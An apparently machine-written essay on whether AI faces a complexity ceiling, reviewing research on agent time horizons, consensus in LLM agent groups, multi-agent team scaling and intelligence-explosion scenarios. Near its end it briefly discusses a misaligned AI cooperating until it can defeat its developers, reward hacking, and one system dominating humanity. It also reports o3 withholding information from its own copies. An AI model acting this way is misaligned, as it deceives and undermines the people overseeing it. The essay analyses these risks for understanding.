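By May 2026, METR had estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, but it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. These measurements therefore provide little evidence about plans that would take a person weeks or months, and a ceiling could lie in that range.

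The 50% standard is also low. If the risk of failure is constant, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete 99% of tasks only when they take a person about 14 minutes or less. Task length is an imperfect measure of coherence because a model that already knows how to solve a problem may need only a few steps to do what takes a person all day. Part of the increase may therefore come from greater knowledge.

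Even so, the horizons are better evidence about a ceiling than error incoherence is, because they measure whether models complete tasks. Within the range measured so far, more capable models have carried out longer plans, even if a larger share of their remaining errors is inconsistent.

### A simulated critical point

Susnjak, McIntosh and colleagues (2024), in *Over the Edge of Chaos?*, argue that AI may have a complexity ceiling. They start from the hypothesis that brains work best at a critical point between order and chaos, and that going too far towards chaos can cause disorders such as epilepsy. They suggest that an AI system that became too complex might pass a similar point and become unstable.

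Their evidence is a simulation of an imaginary AI system with scores between 0 and 1 on 2, 5, 10 or 20 benchmarks. The researchers define the system's complexity as its average score. At first the scores tend to rise a little at each step. Once the average passes 0.8, the program replaces these gains with random changes that are as likely to be negative as positive, and the simulated systems then become erratic.

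The researchers wrote this instability into the rules, so the simulation can't show that real systems would behave the same way. They acknowledge that the 0.8 threshold is arbitrary. With a threshold of 0.6, the systems would have become erratic at 0.6, and without the rule, the scores would have kept rising towards 1.

A benchmark score is also a poor measure of complexity. A model can score higher after better training without having more parts, more varied parts or more links between them. The simulation counts each benchmark as a part, and by that measure the systems with more parts were more stable. Average performance was steadier with 20 benchmarks than with two, because random changes in many scores partly cancel out.

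Susnjak and colleagues developed a method that could help detect instability by looking for a sudden change in how widely benchmark scores vary. With 20 benchmarks, it identified the onset of instability within ten steps in about 95% of new simulations. Developers could apply it to real scores, although a real system might not become unstable as abruptly as a simulated one.

Susnjak and colleagues thought that the language models of 2024 would probably never reach such a point. They expected performance to level off first, because they doubted that the models could really reason or plan, and because good training text was running out. The growth of METR's time horizons since then is evidence against an early plateau. The researchers were more concerned about future systems that keep changing their own connections as they learn, which might drift past a critical point after their developers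 had finished testing them.

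## How many AI agents can work together

METR's time horizons describe agents that work alone. A project that is too long for one agent could go to a team, and starting another thousand agents takes only computing power. But as a team grows, its agents may have trouble keeping up with each other, as people do in growing groups. Researchers can test this far more directly with agents than with people, by running the same task with three agents and then with a thousand, and changing nothing else.

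### Agreement without a leader

Groups often have to agree on things like which side of the road to drive on, where no option is better than another. *Language Understanding as a Constraint on Consensus Size in LLM Societies* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) tested whether AI agents can reach this kind of agreement without a leader.

Half of the agents start with one option and half with the other. At each step, a program picks an agent at random, shows it a list of all the other agents and their current choices, and asks it to choose one of the two options. The agent doesn't see its own last choice, has no memory of earlier steps and isn't told to agree with the others. The options have meaningless names, k and z, because models prefer "yes" to "no" whatever the others choose. The program also swaps the names at random to cancel out any smaller preference for one of them.

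With 50 agents, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus each reached full agreement in all 20 runs. Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

The majority force, *f*, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. If *m* is the share of agents choosing k minus the share choosing z, the chance that the next agent chooses k is

P = ½[1 + tanh(*fm*)]

where tanh is a function that rises in an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. An agent with a majority force of zero chooses at random, and one with a very large majority force always joins the majority.

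Suppose 60% of the agents currently choose k, so *m* is 0.2. If *f* is 0.5, the next agent has a 55% chance of choosing k. That is below 60%, so the group tends to drift back towards an even split. If *f* is 3, the chance is 77%, so k's lead tends to grow. The threshold is an *f* of 1, where the next agent chooses k about as often as the others already do.

A growing lead can stop short of full agreement. If *f* is 1.5, the group settles with about 93% of agents on one side. In a group of 1,000, that leaves about 70 agents on the other side at any moment, and they would all have to switch at nearly the same time for the group to agree fully.

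In a revised version of the paper, De Marzo and colleagues therefore set a stricter threshold for full agreement, requiring *f* to exceed half the natural logarithm of the group's size, N. When everyone else agrees, an agent disagrees with probability 1/(1 + e^(2*f*)). At the threshold this equals 1/(N + 1), so about one agent in the group disagrees at any time. Below the threshold, the time the group needs to reach full agreement grows exponentially with its size.

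The threshold rises with group size, from about 1.7 for 30 agents to 2.2 for 80 and 3.5 for 1,000. The majority force generally fell as groups grew and agents had longer lists to read. The critical group size is the size at which the two are equal. It was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

This is close to a true ceiling for groups organised this way, because giving them more time hardly helps. The ceiling also depends on the model. Across ten models, the majority force in groups of 50 correlated at 0.75 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. De Marzo and colleagues compare the critical sizes with Dunbar's number, but Dunbar's number concerns relationships, which these agents don't have.

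### Newer models and a simple tally

All of those models date from 2024 or earlier. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, repeated the measurement with six models, some much newer. He showed each model lists of different lengths, fitted the same kind of curve to the answers, and used the curves in place of the models to simulate groups.

| Model | Critical size, De Marzo and colleagues | Critical size, Itkin |
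|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | not tested | about 1,600 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | about 900 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | about 1,600 |
| DeepSeek-chat | not tested | no limit |
| GLM-5.2 | not tested | no limit |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | not tested | no limit |

The two columns differ partly because the researchers used different thresholds. Itkin's threshold is a majority force (*f*) of 1 for groups of every size, which is enough for a lasting majority but not for full agreement. DeepSeek-chat's majority force stayed at about 1.9, so by his test it has no size limit. By De Marzo and colleagues' stricter test, 1.9 is enough for only about 45 agents, and a larger group would settle with about 97% on one side. That would be enough to choose a file format, but everyone has to agree on which side of the road to drive on.

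Itkin also misstates some of the earlier results. He gives the limit for Llama 3 70B as 50, which comes from the first version of the paper, and lists GPT-4o as unreported. He says the 0.75 correlation was between MMLU scores and critical group size, but it was between MMLU scores and majority force. These mistakes don't affect his own measurements, and he doesn't claim that his critical sizes match the earlier ones.

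Itkin's most useful experiment explains why some models have a limit. Agents always followed a clear majority, such as 75% against 25%, and the length of the list mattered only when the majority was narrow. When Itkin added the number of agents on each side to the prompt, GPT-4o's majority force stopped falling with group size, and its limit disappeared.

He concludes that GPT-4o had trouble counting. But when he asked it only which option was more common, it did no worse with longer lists. It may be able to count well enough but not do so when asked which option it supports. Either way, adding one sentence to the prompt removed the limit.

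Without a tally, a very large group would still have too much to read. If each of 1,000 agents reads the choices of the other 999, the group reads about a million entries per round. A million agents would read about a trillion. With a tally, each agent reads two numbers, however large the group is.

### Dividing up a job

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six kinds of practical task. The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 260 combinations of model, task and team design. Teams and single agents had the same total computing budget.

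There were four team designs. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program combines their answers. In a centralised team, one agent hands out the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate each other. A hybrid team has a coordinator and some direct discussion between agents.

| Task | Single agent's success | Change with best team design | Change with worst team design |
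|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

These changes are percentages of the single agent's success rate. In financial analysis, for example, the best teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. Across all tasks and designs, the average change was −0.3%.

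Financial analysis suits a team because it splits into parts. One agent can read news about regulation while a second searches company filings and a third studies the effects on operations. A coordinator then combines their findings. Making an object in the video game Minecraft suits a team less because it is a short sequence of steps. To build a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and made the wall. In a centralised team, only the third agent did necessary work, after one had researched the recipe and another had checked an inventory that everyone could already see.

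Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds at about 45% of tasks, because there is less left to improve but coordination takes just as much effort. This is only a rough rule. Decentralised teams did slightly better than a single agent on the office tasks, even though the single agent already succeeded at 62.9% of them. On command-line tasks, a single agent succeeded at only 34.4%, yet centralised teams did much worse. The statistical evidence for the threshold was also only suggestive once the researchers corrected for the number of effects they had tested. Even if the rule is right, better models could still benefit from teams on harder tasks, where a single agent would succeed less than 45% of the time.

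Independent teams had an error amplification factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for centralised teams. These figures estimate, from records of the agents' work, how much extra computation coordination failures caused, not how many more wrong answers the teams gave. Independent teams failed at 63% of tasks on average and single agents at 53.4%, so the independent teams' failure rate was only about 1.2 times as high. Centralised teams failed about as often as single agents, which supports having the work checked.

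The researchers also built a statistical model to predict how well a given team would do. It explained about 37% of the variation in results not used to build it. A version that used only the AI model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination added little. The full model was better at ranking designs, and picked the best one in 87% of new cases.

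### What a larger team costs

In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the number of turns that a team of *n* agents took was roughly

2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

so doubling a large team would multiply its turns by about 3.3. If turns grew in proportion to the number of pairs, they would roughly quadruple.

A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, and the formula predicts about 157 for a team of ten. If the average budget of 4,800 tokens were spread evenly, the single agent would have about 670 tokens per turn and the team of ten about 30, barely enough for a sentence. Kim and colleagues call this a "hard resource ceiling" beyond three or four agents. With 22 times the budget, however, a team of ten would have as many tokens per turn as the single agent, whereas a complexity ceiling would remain even with ample resources.

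The formula is also uncertain for larger teams. Most teams had no more than four agents, and the formula mixes different team designs. With three agents, independent teams took 11 turns and decentralised teams took 26, so part of the apparent effect of size may come from design. In a smaller experiment with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. The more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer agents when they debated each other.

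Even without coordination costs, some tasks gain little from extra agents because one step has to wait for another. In computing, Amdahl's law gives the largest possible speed-up from *s* processors as

1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

where *p* is the share of the work that they can do at the same time.

| Share that agents can do at the same time | 5 agents | 100 agents | Unlimited agents |
|---|---|---|---|
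| 90% | 3.6 times as fast | 9.2 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested this with teams of one to five agents. Each team had 20 programming jobs, and the researchers varied how many depended on earlier ones. Adding agents sped up the work most when nearly all the jobs were independent and hardly at all when most depended on others, as the law predicts. On the independent jobs, GPT-5.2 teams and Gemini 3 Flash teams fell short of the largest possible speed-up, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 teams came close to it.

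Under Amdahl's law, the benefit of adding agents levels off, but a large team does no worse than a small one because the extra agents have nothing to do. A larger team does worse only if its members also interfere with each other's work, for example by overwriting the same file.

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of one to 32 agents build web applications, such as an online shop and a library system, and measured the average number of tokens used per agent. That average fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose in larger teams.

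Tokens per agent is a strange measure of efficiency, because adding agents to the same job can lower it even if they contribute nothing. The rise after eight agents is more informative, because it means total token use grew faster than the number of agents, even though the application stayed the same. This suggests that coordination or duplicated work took up a growing share of the tokens, but it doesn't show that large teams built worse applications or failed to finish them.

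Wu and colleagues then tried a version of the surgical team that Fred Brooks recommended for human programmers. A coordinator divides the work among specialists, who mostly communicate through the coordinator. The team produced work of similar quality to that of agents organised in other ways and used a similar number of tokens, but it took longer.

### Thirty agents with the opinions of two

A team can also be less useful than its size suggests because its members all think alike. When each member of a group contributes less as the group grows, psychologists call it the Ringelmann effect, after Maximilien Ringelmann, who studied it in people more than a century ago. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measured a similar effect in AI agents that all answer the same question.

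They estimated a team's effective size, the number of independent agents whose answers would carry as much information. If N agents' answers have a correlation of *r*, the effective size is

N / [1 + (N − 1)*r*]

If the correlation *r* is zero, 30 agents count as 30. If *r* is 0.5, they count as 1.9, and adding more agents can't raise that above two. In general, the effective size can't exceed 1/*r*, so it can keep growing only if *r* falls as the team gets larger.

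This matters because a vote among agents, like a vote among one agent's repeated attempts, corrects only the mistakes that they don't share.

In most of the experiments, the agents ran on small models that anyone can download. They answered a question separately and then revised their answers twice after reading what the others had written. With enough agents, the effective size levelled off at these values:

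| Questions | Copies of one model | Three model families |
|---|---|---|
| Hard multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Hard) | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Maths word problems (GSM-Hard) | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Debate made the answers to the maths problems much less varied. When agents saw only their own earlier answer, 30 of them had an effective size of about six. The effective size was nearly the same when Bertalanič and Fortuna showed them other agents' answers to unrelated questions. Accuracy on these problems rose from about 10% to between 26 and 28% whether agents debated or only reviewed their own work, so the improvement seems to have come from the second look rather than the discussion.

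A low effective size is not always a fault. Thirty agents that all give the right answer count as one, because their answers don't differ. So Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured whether agents tended to be right and wrong on the same questions. This measure levelled off too, even on the maths problems when agents didn't debate.

More capable models may make this worse. Teams of Qwen2.5-32B copies levelled off at an effective size of 1.04 on the hard multiple-choice questions, compared with 1.2 for teams of the smaller 7B version. Mixing models from three companies helped, but even those teams were equivalent to fewer than three independent agents.

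The extra agents in these experiments were wasteful but harmless, so this is a limit on how much a team can gain from size, not a point at which it breaks down. This limit applies mainly to agents that do the same job. When agents work on different parts of a program, each one needs to do its own part well, and independent opinions matter mostly when one agent checks another's work.

### Automated firms

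The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that firms run entirely by AI could avoid many of the problems that limit human ones. A human firm takes months to train a new employee, while an automated firm could copy its best worker, along with everything that worker knows. The copies could share a memory, so none of them would have to rely on a manager's summary. The firm could also pass what each copy learns on to all the others.

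If he is right, much of the research on human organisations would not apply to these firms. Copying a trained programmer would avoid most of the delay behind Brooks's law. In Oliver Williamson's model, messages lose some of their content at each level of a hierarchy, and halving that loss allows a firm with billions of workers.

Copies with the same knowledge may not help each other, however. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of a model in a game with 100 pieces of information. Each copy had two tasks at a time, and each task needed four pieces, most of which other copies held. Asking for a piece and sending one were free, the sender kept the piece it sent, and every copy was told to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds by always asking, sending and submitting.

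Ten copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many tasks as the program. OpenAI's o3 completed only 17%, while o3-mini, a less capable model, completed 50%. Across the eight models, the researchers found no clear relationship between general capability and performance in the game.

To find out why o3 did so badly, they automated one half of the exchange at a time. When a program answered every request, o3 completed 95% as many tasks as perfect play, so it could ask for information and use it. When the program made all the requests and o3 answered them, o3 completed 15%. It was withholding information from its own copies, even though it gained nothing from this.

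These failures were fairly easy to fix. Models that withheld information did much better when they received a small bonus for sharing it, and models that struggled with the task itself did about twice as well with step-by-step instructions. The failures therefore don't indicate a fixed limit on the size of an automated firm, but they do show that its managers could not assume that copies would cooperate.

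A shared memory has a different limit, because agents have to read it. Suppose each of 1,000 agents writes 500 words an hour. To know everything the others are doing, each agent would have to read about half a million words an hour, and twice as many if the firm doubled in size. The firm would soon need summaries or a way to decide who reads what, and either could cause an agent to miss something important. An AI agent can read far more than a human manager, so the firm might grow much larger than one run by humans before this became a problem.

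Copying an agent also doesn't speed up work that has to be done in order. A thousand copies of a programmer can't test a program until one of them has written it. If the original has a blind spot, every copy has it too, including the ones that check the others' work.

None of these experiments tested merged experience, because their agents ran on models that did not change as they worked. If merging works, agents would need fewer messages, since each would already have what the others had learned. But merging would also make them more alike, so they would probably make more of the same mistakes. A firm could leave some agents out of the merging as independent checkers, or run the checkers on a different company's model, but they would miss some of the benefits.

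### Twelve hundred agents at once

The largest of these teams had 32 agents, apart from the groups that only had to choose between two options. The experiments therefore can't show whether hundreds of agents could work together on one project.

Suppose 1,200 agents tried to work together, and each sent 50 messages to other members. The group would contain 719,400 possible pairs. Even if each of the 60,000 messages passed between a different pair, more than 90% of the pairs would never communicate directly. A shared message board would avoid this problem, because each agent would need a link only to the board, and one agent's post could reach all the others.

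If a group of 1,200 agents finished its project without a human organiser, any limit on the number of agents would have to be higher, at least for that kind of work. Some work, such as searching a program for a flaw, would suit a large group unusually well because agents can try different ideas at the same time and only one has to succeed. Success also wouldn't show that the group was efficient, since 120 agents might have done the same with far fewer messages.

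## What a ceiling would mean for advanced AI and for the long-term future

The argument that advanced AI will meet a complexity ceiling has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Known minds and societies fail or stall when they become too complex.
2. The causes are general, so they affect any mind or society.
3. Designers cannot remove these causes.
4. Advanced AI will therefore meet a ceiling.

The first premise combines a well-supported claim, that many systems stall as they become more complex, with a weak one, that complexity causes lasting failure. Large software teams, for example, produce less per person than small ones. Lasting failure from complexity is much rarer, and the clearest examples are leaderless groups of AI agents that can't reach full agreement above a certain size. States have collapsed for many reasons, and nobody has found a mind that went mad because it was too complex.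 Today's societies still work, though they are more complex than any that collapsed in the past.

The second premise is doubtful because many of the causes are specific to people or cells. An AI agent doesn't have thin axons or need to keep up friendships. Some causes are general, including the speed of light, the growing number of pairs in a group, and the instability that May found in randomly linked systems. But these mainly limit how strongly and quickly a system's parts can depend on each other, and a system can grow very large without increasing that dependence.

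The main objection to the third premise is that designers have already removed some of these causes. Adding one sentence to a prompt removed the limit on groups of GPT-4o agents in Itkin's simulations. A defender of the premise could reply that such fixes have drawbacks, since a tally leaves out the reasons for each choice and modules work together less closely. These drawbacks are a reason to expect some limit on minds in which every part depends on every other, but designers can build other kinds.

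Even if all three premises were true, the ceiling could be anywhere. Walsh suggested a limit by analogy with human groups, but thought it might be close to human intelligence or far above it. He doubted that machine intelligence would grow at a runaway pace, but in the same 2016 article he predicted that AI would surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years.

### A ceiling just above human level

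In an intelligence explosion, AI improves AI at a rising rate. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could do the same.

If no mind could be much more complex than a human's, this process might soon stop producing more complex minds, but it could still produce cheaper ones. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. The report notes that costs could fall this way even if the best models stopped improving. The estimate extends recent trends, and the report acknowledges that costs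 may fall more slowly.

AI could also keep speeding up its own progress by improving hardware. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even if software improvements level off quickly, AI that improves chip technology as well could still cause an intelligence explosion.

A low ceiling on complexity wouldn't limit AI to human-level achievements. Genewein and colleagues cite a project in which AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. That may require much more speed than a human programmer has, but not necessarily a more complex mind.

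If the ceiling were low, no single mind could outthink all the others by much, and a developer that reached the ceiling first would soon have rivals at the same level. One company could still dominate by running more minds than everyone else. If it had 100 million copies of a model and each competitor had a million, its advantage would depend on how well the copies worked together, so coordination research would be very valuable.

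### Growing by adding minds

A ceiling on single minds doesn't limit what AI can achieve if societies of minds can keep growing. Human societies grew millions of times larger without a matching change in people's brains.

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argues that earlier leaps in intelligence came from larger social units, not better individual brains, and that AI will develop in the same way. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts, for example, didn't need to understand what the accounting system did for the whole economy. The paper predicts that billions of people will eventually work with trillions of AI agents, and that an agent with a hard problem will copy itself, divide the work among the copies and combine their results.

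If one agent made ten copies of itself and each copy did the same, the twelfth generation would contain a trillion agents. But if each generation passed on 90% of the intentions it received, as in the earlier example of Williamson's model, only 28% of the first agent's intentions would reach the twelfth. A society of this size would need ways to correct the losses, or agents that could do most of their work without instructions from above.

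Evans and colleagues suggest building institutions with well-defined roles for agents. A court works even if the judge, lawyers and jurors have never met, because each knows what the others' roles involve. An agent in a similar institution would need to know a few roles instead of a trillion individuals. This would make coordination much easier, although Evans and colleagues don't test the idea in their essay.

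Their main experimental evidence comes from single models. When models such as DeepSeek-R1 work on a hard problem, they produce something like a debate between several points of view, and the researchers report that encouraging these debates improved accuracy. This suggests disagreement helps reasoning, but a debate among a few viewpoints in one model is very different from cooperation among a trillion agents.

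A society of minds could have a ceiling of its own. But to show that complexity limits AI in general, someone would have to show that it limits both single minds and every way of combining them.

### A ceiling far above human level

A distant ceiling would barely affect the early stages of an intelligence explosion. Suppose the most complex workable mind is a million times as complex as a human's. If AI started at the human level and doubled in complexity every year, it would reach the ceiling in about 20 years. Raising the ceiling another millionfold would add only about 20 more years of growth.

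Physical limits might stop AI progress before a complexity ceiling does. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that computers could do at most about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule if each operation erases around ten bits. Today's computers do about 10¹³, so their energy efficiency could improve about three million times. Computers that avoided erasing information could be even more efficient.

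It is harder to say how far software could improve. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* bases part of its estimate on interviews in which people guessed how much more efficient AI could become than a brain. It calls its own allowance for improvements nobody had specifically identified "especially ungrounded".

Some tasks would remain difficult even for a mind whose complexity had no ceiling. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, explain that small uncertainties grow exponentially in a chaotic system such as the weather. Weather simulations become useless after about ten days. If the error in a forecast doubled every day, measurements a thousand times as precise would add only about ten days of useful forecasting. A superintelligence would therefore predict next year's storms little better than people do, but that wouldn't mean its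 mind was failing. Heninger and Johnson add that if parts of human behaviour are chaotic, even a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people precisely over long periods.

A high ceiling makes it more likely that a single system will dominate. If two developers double their systems' abilities every year and one starts a year earlier, the earlier system stays twice as capable as the other until it reaches the ceiling. If growth accelerates, the gap widens. The second developer can catch up once the first system stops improving, but by then that system may control the resources its rival needs.

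Research on coordination between AI agents would matter less in this case, because one mind might be able to do the work of many. Coordination between people would matter more, since companies and governments would have to agree on how to handle a powerful system before one of them gained a decisive lead.

### A ceiling that moves with the design

The evidence from organisations, modular systems and AI teams best fits a movable limit. Progress would then slow near each limit and speed up again after a redesign. An AI that could redesign itself might raise its own ceiling repeatedly, and how fast it did so would depend on how quickly redesigns became harder.

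Suppose each redesign doubles the limit and the first takes a year.

| Time each redesign takes | Redesigns completed in seven years | Limit after seven years |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the last | 7 | 128 times as high |
| Twice as long as the last | 3 | 8 times as high |
| Half as long as the last | Infinitely many, all within two years | Infinite |

The last row can't happen in reality because something else, such as the time it takes to build chips, would slow the process first. Genewein and colleagues expect obstacles like this to turn runaway growth into an S-shaped curve, but they say nobody knows when that would begin. The gains from each redesign may also shrink. In an example from Walsh, each generation of AI improves by half as much as the previous one, so its intelligence never more than doubles.

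A new design can spread more easily than a large stock of chips. If rivals could copy the design from a published paper or a stolen file, no system would keep its lead for long. A developer that kept its designs secret, or redesigned its systems faster than others could copy them, might still dominate.

Research on coordination could raise the ceiling. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) argues that researchers should study societies of AI agents as a subject in their own right, and that the field still lacks a coherent framework for defining and modelling them. This research could help people predict when a large group of agents will fail, but it could also help someone build a larger group that doesn't, so we couldn't rely on the ceiling as a permanent protection against powerful AI.

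### Whether a ceiling would make AI safer

Sohl-Dickstein thinks that AI with inconsistent goals would be less dangerous than AI that pursued one wrong goal relentlessly. He compares its failures to industrial accidents, such as an AI in charge of a chemical plant opening the wrong valve without any plan to harm people. He also expects these failures to be less of a surprise, because incoherent behaviour would be obvious throughout development, while a coherent AI with the wrong goal might cooperate until it could win a conflict with its developers. If models started to become more coherent as they became more intelligent, he would treat that as a warning sign.

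Hägele and colleagues think this forecast makes some kinds of safety research relatively more important, such as work on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored during training.

An incoherent agent can still overpower a weaker one. People drain wetlands and pay to restore them, and protect some animals while destroying the habitats of others. These actions follow no single plan, but human decisions still determine whether many species survive. A wolf may pursue its goals more consistently than a government does, but it can't stop the government from building a motorway. In a discussion of *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, one commenter compared humanity's future position to that of an ant colony whose wishes would soon stop mattering.

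This reply is a strong argument against the idea that incoherence makes powerful AI harmless. It doesn't show that incoherent AI is as dangerous as equally capable coherent AI, since an agent that constantly undoes its own work is easier to resist. But AI companies have a reason to select the more coherent models, because customers want agents that finish their work, so models that undermine themselves are less likely to get control of anything important.

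AI agents could also cause serious accidents without having the wrong goals. If they took a billion actions a day and one in a million caused an accident, there would be 1,000 accidents a day. Most might be trivial, but an agent that managed a power grid or a laboratory could do great damage with a single mistake.

A ceiling would prevent a catastrophe only if it were below the ability needed to cause one and a group of agents couldn't get around it. A ceiling could also create a danger. Suppose a country lets an AI system run its electricity grid, and the system works well for years as engineers connect more power stations and factories. If the system then passes its ceiling and fails, the country may no longer have enough people who know how to run the grid without it.

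### Burnout and the Fermi paradox

The Fermi paradox is the puzzle that the universe seems suitable for technological civilisations, but nobody has seen clear evidence of any except our own. In *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, Wong and Bartlett (2022) propose that civilisations either grow until they can no longer innovate fast enough to avoid collapse, or choose to stop growing. Either way, they don't spread across the galaxy.

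The proposal starts from research on cities. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, compared cities of different sizes and found that many quantities roughly follow the formula

Y = Y₀N^β

N is a city's population, Y is the quantity, Y₀ is a constant, and β shows how quickly Y rises with population. If β is more than 1, larger cities have more Y per person.

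| Quantity | β | Amount in a city twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| New patents, United States | 1.27 | 2.4 times |
| Serious crimes, United States | 1.16 | 2.2 |
| Total wages, United States | 1.12 | 2.2 |
| Total electricity use, Germany | 1.07 | 2.1 |
| Household electricity use, Germany | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| Road surface, Germany | 0.83 | 1.8 |
| Petrol sales, United States | 0.79 | 1.7 |

Bettencourt and colleagues attribute the values above 1 to social contact, since people in larger cities exchange more ideas, and more diseases. They then assume that a city divides its resources between maintaining its present population and adding people. If maintaining a person takes R units of resources per unit of time and adding one takes E units, the population grows at the rate

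dN/dt = (Y₀/E)N^β − (R/E)N

If β is less than 1, maintenance eventually uses up all the resources and growth stops. If β is 1 and there is a surplus, growth is exponential. If β is more than 1 and the city is large enough to have a surplus, the surplus per person rises as the city grows, so the growth rate keeps rising. The equation then predicts an infinite population at a finite date, called a singularity. A real city would run out of resources first, unless an innovation changed the conditions and started a new cycle of growth.

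The time before the next singularity is roughly proportional to 1/N^(β−1), where N is the population at the start of the cycle. Suppose a civilisation of a million people has 100 years.

| Population at start of cycle | Years until singularity if β = 1.2 | If β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 100 |
| 10 million | 63 | 32 |
| 100 million | 40 | 10 |
| 1 billion | 25 | 3 |
| 10 billion | 16 | 1 |

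Wong and Bartlett suggest that the internet may be turning the world into something like a single city, with β above 1. With β at 1.2, such a civilisation would be too slow by the time it reached 10 billion people if it needed 20 years to develop and adopt each major innovation. They call this failure burnout. They think contact between artificial agents could raise β further and bring burnout closer. But AI might also speed up innovation and postpone it.

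They argue that when β is between 1 and 2, a civilisation could in theory survive forever by innovating in time for every singularity, though a war or an environmental crisis would eventually make it miss one. The claim that it could survive forever holds if the population rises by a fixed number of people per cycle. If the population rises tenfold per cycle, as in the table, the cycles shorten so quickly that, with β at 1.2, infinitely many would have to fit into about 271 years. The civilisation would have to stop growing at that pace even if nothing else went wrong.

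Civilisations that notice the danger might avoid burnout by prioritising stability over growth, which Wong and Bartlett call a homeostatic awakening. Their small examples are the recovery of the ozone layer, the 1982 moratorium on whaling, and the reduction in nuclear warheads from more than 70,000 to fewer than 14,000. These show that people can cooperate to reduce a specific danger, but none required the world economy to stop growing.

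The evidence that cities need disproportionately more energy as they grow is thin. In Bettencourt and colleagues' data, total electricity use rises only slightly faster than population, household use rises in proportion to it, and petrol sales rise more slowly. The growth equation also requires resources that can support additional people, such as food and fuel, and patents and wages can at most help a city obtain these.

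Comparing cities may also reveal little about how any one of them grows. Suppose a town of 100,000 people covers 100 square kilometres and a city of a million covers 500. Comparing them gives a β of about 0.7 for land area, even if each one's area grows exactly in proportion to its population. *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities* (Marquis and Barthelemy, 2026) found this pattern in 19 real cities. Comparing them gave a β of about 0.5 to 0.7, although each city's area grew roughly in proportion to its population.

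A comparison of wages across 363 American urban areas in 2006 gave a β of 1.13. When Marquis and Barthelemy followed the same areas over time, the average β was between 4 and 5. Wages also rise over the years for reasons other than population growth, so the higher figure doesn't show that growth caused such a steep rise. But the difference between the two figures does show that a comparison across cities can't predict how a particular city will develop, let alone a planet.

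The comparisons are disputed. *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws* (2013) reports that most urban quantities rise in proportion to population, no matter how researchers draw the city boundaries. According to *Urban Scaling Laws* (2024), a review of the field, the choice of boundary can change whether the scaling exponent β is above or below 1. If β is exactly 1, the equation gives exponential growth, which can still exhaust resources but doesn't require ever faster innovation.

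The world's population isn't following the predicted path either, because its growth rate has fallen since the 1960s. Wong and Bartlett acknowledge that their hypothesis has no evidence yet and depends on the city equation being correct and applying to global and alien civilisations.

Even if the burnout theory is right, burnout would limit growth rather than complexity. Tainter argues that societies fail because added complexity brings diminishing returns, whereas in the burnout theory they fail because increasing returns make growth accelerate. A civilisation that stopped growing could keep its complexity, and might become more complex without adding people or using more energy.

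To explain the Fermi paradox, the theory must also apply to nearly every civilisation, because we might notice even one that kept spreading. Settlements around different stars would be hard to describe as one city, since messages between them would take years. If one burned out, the others could carry on.
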